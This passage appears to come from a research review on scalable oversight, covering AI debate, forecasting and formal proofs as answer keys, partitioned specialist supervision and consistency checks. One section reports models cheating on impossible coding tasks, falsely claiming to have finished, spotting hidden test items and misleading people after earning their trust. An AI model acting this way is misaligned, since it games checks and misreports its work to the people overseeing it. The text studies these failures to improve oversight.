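The third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but the critic helped only one of them. With simpler instructions to the judge, that gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when it had one.

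Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests it would be useful to measure how often members of human groups check an AI's claims for themselves. It also suggests a shorter procedure, because the critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing. The researchers recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. But that test needs known answers, so nobody could run it on the questions where oversight matters most.

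Hidden-profile tasks would let researchers control exactly how much the people and the AI each know. Suppose 12 facts decide between two options. In some groups the people hold nine of the facts and the AI holds the other three. In others they hold six each, and in the rest the people hold three and the AI holds nine. Half the AIs in each condition argue for the wrong option. The experimenter wrote the facts, so the answer key stays valid however little the people know. This design is only a proposal; Zercher and colleagues compared chatbots that had all the facts with chatbots that had some of them, but did not instruct either kind to mislead.

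Such an experiment would vary only what the AI knows, not how well it reasons. This matters because, as Elasky and colleagues note, earlier studies found that debate helped more when the judge could not see the evidence. Debate may help much less when everyone has the facts but the argument is too hard to follow.

### Keys that need no expert

Later events can supply the answers, as they do in forecasting experiments, however capable the AI is. But skill on questions that events settle may not carry over to other questions. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that language models' forecasting ability varied sharply with the subject and with how the researchers framed the question. Giving the models recent news improved their accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours.

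Later research findings can also supply the answer key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that finished after a model's training ended. Non-experts would work on the same problem with AI help, in teams that differ in structure and review methods, and researchers would see which teams reached the published result. This is also only a proposal, but it is close to the group experiments in earlier sections and requires the kind of judgment that real research needs. The answer key would be only as reliable as the published finding.

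**Computer-checked proofs** are the strongest answer keys. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the proof's author or understand the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving a basic kind of logic problem takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the Lean proof that came with it and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Many earlier results had assumed the hypothesis was true, so an expert's answer key from September might well have marked the right answer wrong. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI released a proof, also with a Lean version, of another open problem, the Unique Games Conjecture.

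Researchers could use such results to test groups before the answers become public. One AI would argue in ordinary language that a conjecture is true, another would argue that it is false, and a group of mathematicians would decide which to believe. The formal proof would then show whether the group was right. Researchers could also include faulty proofs. They might not need to tell the AI to write them, since Bowkis and colleagues cite cases of models producing convincing but false proofs without being told to.

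A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Software tests have a similar weakness. When Elasky and colleagues read AI debates about one set of programming problems, they found tests that did not match the written instructions. A proof checker also provides an answer key only for problems that somebody has solved, which may be the ones with the clearest arguments.

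### Splitting the question among specialists

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several can each rule something out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has the answer. If not, the researcher has ruled out one wrong answer, and because the specialist was picked at random, each wrong answer was equally likely to be ruled out.

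Now suppose the AI's accuracy is *A*. It picks a wrong answer on a fraction 1 − *A* of questions, and that answer is the ruled-out one 1 time in *K* − 1. The fraction of questions on which the AI picks the ruled-out answer is therefore *m* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*m*

If each question has four options and one has been ruled out, an AI that picks the ruled-out option 10 percent of the time has an accuracy of 70 percent, assuming it picks each wrong option equally often. The researcher can work this out without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

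A rejection gives less precision than a full answer. To match the precision of *n* full answers, a researcher needs *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) rejections, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. At 70 percent accuracy, matching 100 full answers takes 386 rejections with four options and 2,100 with 16.

The estimate is also sensitive to specialists' mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time on questions with four options, and 5 percent of the options that specialists reject are actually correct. The AI would then pick the rejected option on 7.7 percent of questions instead of 3.3 percent, and its estimated accuracy would be 77 percent. This matters most for an AI that outperforms the specialists, because their mistakes would count against it.

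An uneven draw can cause the opposite error. Suppose an AI is wrong on 30 percent of four-option questions and always picks the same tempting answer when it is wrong. If specialists chose which answer to rule out, they might reject the tempting one only 10 percent of the time and absurd ones the rest of the time. The AI's estimated accuracy would be 91 percent instead of the true 70 percent. Picking the specialist at random prevents this.

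Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing questions, using the known answers to generate the rejections. On medical abstracts, the estimate from rejections alone was 68.8 percent, close to the 70.4 percent from full answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, rejections alone gave a very imprecise estimate of 10.8 percent, compared with 19.4 percent from full answers. No specialists took part, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real specialists would be wrong or unsure.

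The method can find an answer that no single expert knows, but only if the experts' combined knowledge is enough to determine it. If every specialist answered every question correctly, the researcher could find the right answer by elimination, much as a group solves a hidden profile by pooling its facts. The design doesn't work for answers that belong to nobody's field or to several fields at once.

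### Checking for contradictions

Forecasts can contradict one another before anyone knows what will happen. Suppose an AI gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election that only one can win. Someone could sell it a 60-cent bet on each party that pays a dollar if that party wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so the seller makes at least 20 cents.

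In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure how badly forecasts contradict one another. They checked whether forecasts by models from 2024 followed ten rules of probability. Under one rule, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent. Under another, the probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second if the first happens.

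Some of these checks predicted accuracy well and others did not. Across models, the correlation between contradictions and the Brier score ranged from 0.92 for the rule about two events, on one set of questions, to −0.36 for the rule about opposites, on another. A positive correlation means that models with more contradictions were less accurate. The paper also includes 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which researchers can use to compare forecasters now.

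More recent evidence is mixed on whether models still contradict themselves. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handled nested and mutually exclusive events reliably. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found many contradictions in a system that used GPT-5.1 and web searches. The system researched each related question separately, which gave contradictions more chances to arise.

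Removing contradictions does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts without special training, it removed every contradiction they measured, but the Brier score got about 4 percent worse. A model they trained for this task removed 82 to 90 percent of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. However, they trained it on questions with known outcomes, so this improvement also depended on having known answers.

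A contradiction between forecasts proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If an AI gives 50 percent to an event and 70 percent to its opposite, its two errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points, but the error could be in either forecast or both. Passing the checks proves even less, because a forecaster can pass several of them by answering 50 percent to everything, or by giving 90 percent to an event that has almost no chance and 10 percent to its opposite.

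The same logic could test group judgment without an answer key. Researchers would randomly assign an AI to argue for a claim in half the groups and for its opposite in the other half. Suppose 80 percent of groups believe the AI when it argues for the claim, and 70 percent believe it when it argues for the opposite. If the claim is true, 80 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second are right, or 55 percent overall. If it is false, 45 percent are right overall. Researchers can therefore tell that the groups' accuracy was close to that of a coin flip without knowing whether the claim is true.

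A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. Suppose 90 percent of groups believe the AI when it argues for one answer, and 20 percent believe it when it argues for the other. Overall accuracy is then either 85 or 15 percent, depending on which answer is true. The groups may have recognized the truth, or they may all share the same false belief. This proposed design can therefore show that a form of AI help leaves people easy to mislead, but not that it leads them to the truth.

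### An AI that is honest only when someone can check

All these methods face the objection that an AI could be reliable on every question with a known answer and misleading on the rest. This could happen without any intent to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training a model on human approval corrects the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where people are worst at finding them. Models can also behave differently when a task is too hard. The same paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and, in 29 percent of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

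Researchers can at least find out whether people would notice bad advice by giving some of them **an assistant instructed to mislead**. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Depending on the participant, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth tested how much people trusted it by then.

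When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a helpful AI 67 percent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the one that had always been right 38 percent, but the researchers found no reliable difference. People can't get such feedback on questions that no expert can answer, so they would have little chance to learn that an AI was misleading them.

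Feedback can also create trust that a misleading AI could exploit. In the first experiment, 24 people had four conversations with an AI that was right every time and then a fifth in which it argued for a falsehood. Their confidence moved toward the false answer by an estimated 46 points, about as far as confidence moved among everyone with a helpful AI. The sample is small, and each person had started out unsure about the last question, so they had little reason to resist. Still, this is close to the situation in the objection, and the AI's good record on checkable questions did not protect people.

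Experiments like this measure how easily a dishonest assistant can fool people, but they can't show whether a particular assistant is dishonest. To test that, researchers could hide test items among the questions that people bring to the AI. If the AI misled people on 5 percent of questions, 60 hidden items would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case.

That calculation assumes the AI treats the hidden items like any others. It might recognize them, since questions with known answers may be easier or more neatly written. Researchers can also give the test away by accident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research assistant that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name.

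Choosing the test items after the AI has answered would avoid this problem. Groups might judge 1,000 difficult questions with AI help. The researchers would then draw 60 at random and do whatever work is needed to settle them, such as new experiments or months of specialist study. Neither the AI nor the people could predict which answers would be checked. This method would produce answer keys for some questions that lack them, but it can't help with questions that no amount of work would settle.

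An AI can also persuade people without leaving them better informed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change people's views on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Models were 27 percent more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when simply told to persuade. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. A change of mind after a conversation full of facts is therefore poor evidence that someone has learned anything.

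Most of the political questions in the study had no correct answer, but the models made 466,769 claims that could be checked, and the researchers checked them using AI and professional fact-checkers. This suggests a partial remedy, since an experiment on a question without a known answer can still score the accuracy of the claims people hear and the claims they come to believe. Those scores will contain mistakes, as the disagreements in *NewsBench* show.

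### Questions about values and policy

Some questions have no answer key because they depend on more than facts. When a group decides whether to lower the voting age, no later event will show that it chose correctly. Researchers can still measure whether members support the result, whether the process was fair to them, and whether they understand one another better.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system designed for such questions. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

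In the original 2024 experiments, people endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave extra weight to the minority. The designers deliberately did not consider whether the opinions were well informed, so a group could agree on a statement based on a false belief and still count as a success.

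Tessler and colleagues recognize that larger groups would bring back the problem of oversight, because nobody can easily tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions is faithful to them or partly made up. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally combining the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level to see where a view had disappeared.

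Even when nobody knows which policy is best, researchers can test whether the final statement reports people's views accurately. They could write 1,000 opinions in which, say, 620 support a proposal, 300 oppose it because of its cost, and 80 oppose it for a reason that nobody else mentions. They could then check whether the final statement reported those views accurately, and whether human readers noticed when it did not. They could also test members before and after the discussion on relevant facts, such as how many 16-year-olds vote where the law allows it. If an AI raised support for the final statement but lowered scores on those facts, it would have increased agreement by misinforming people.
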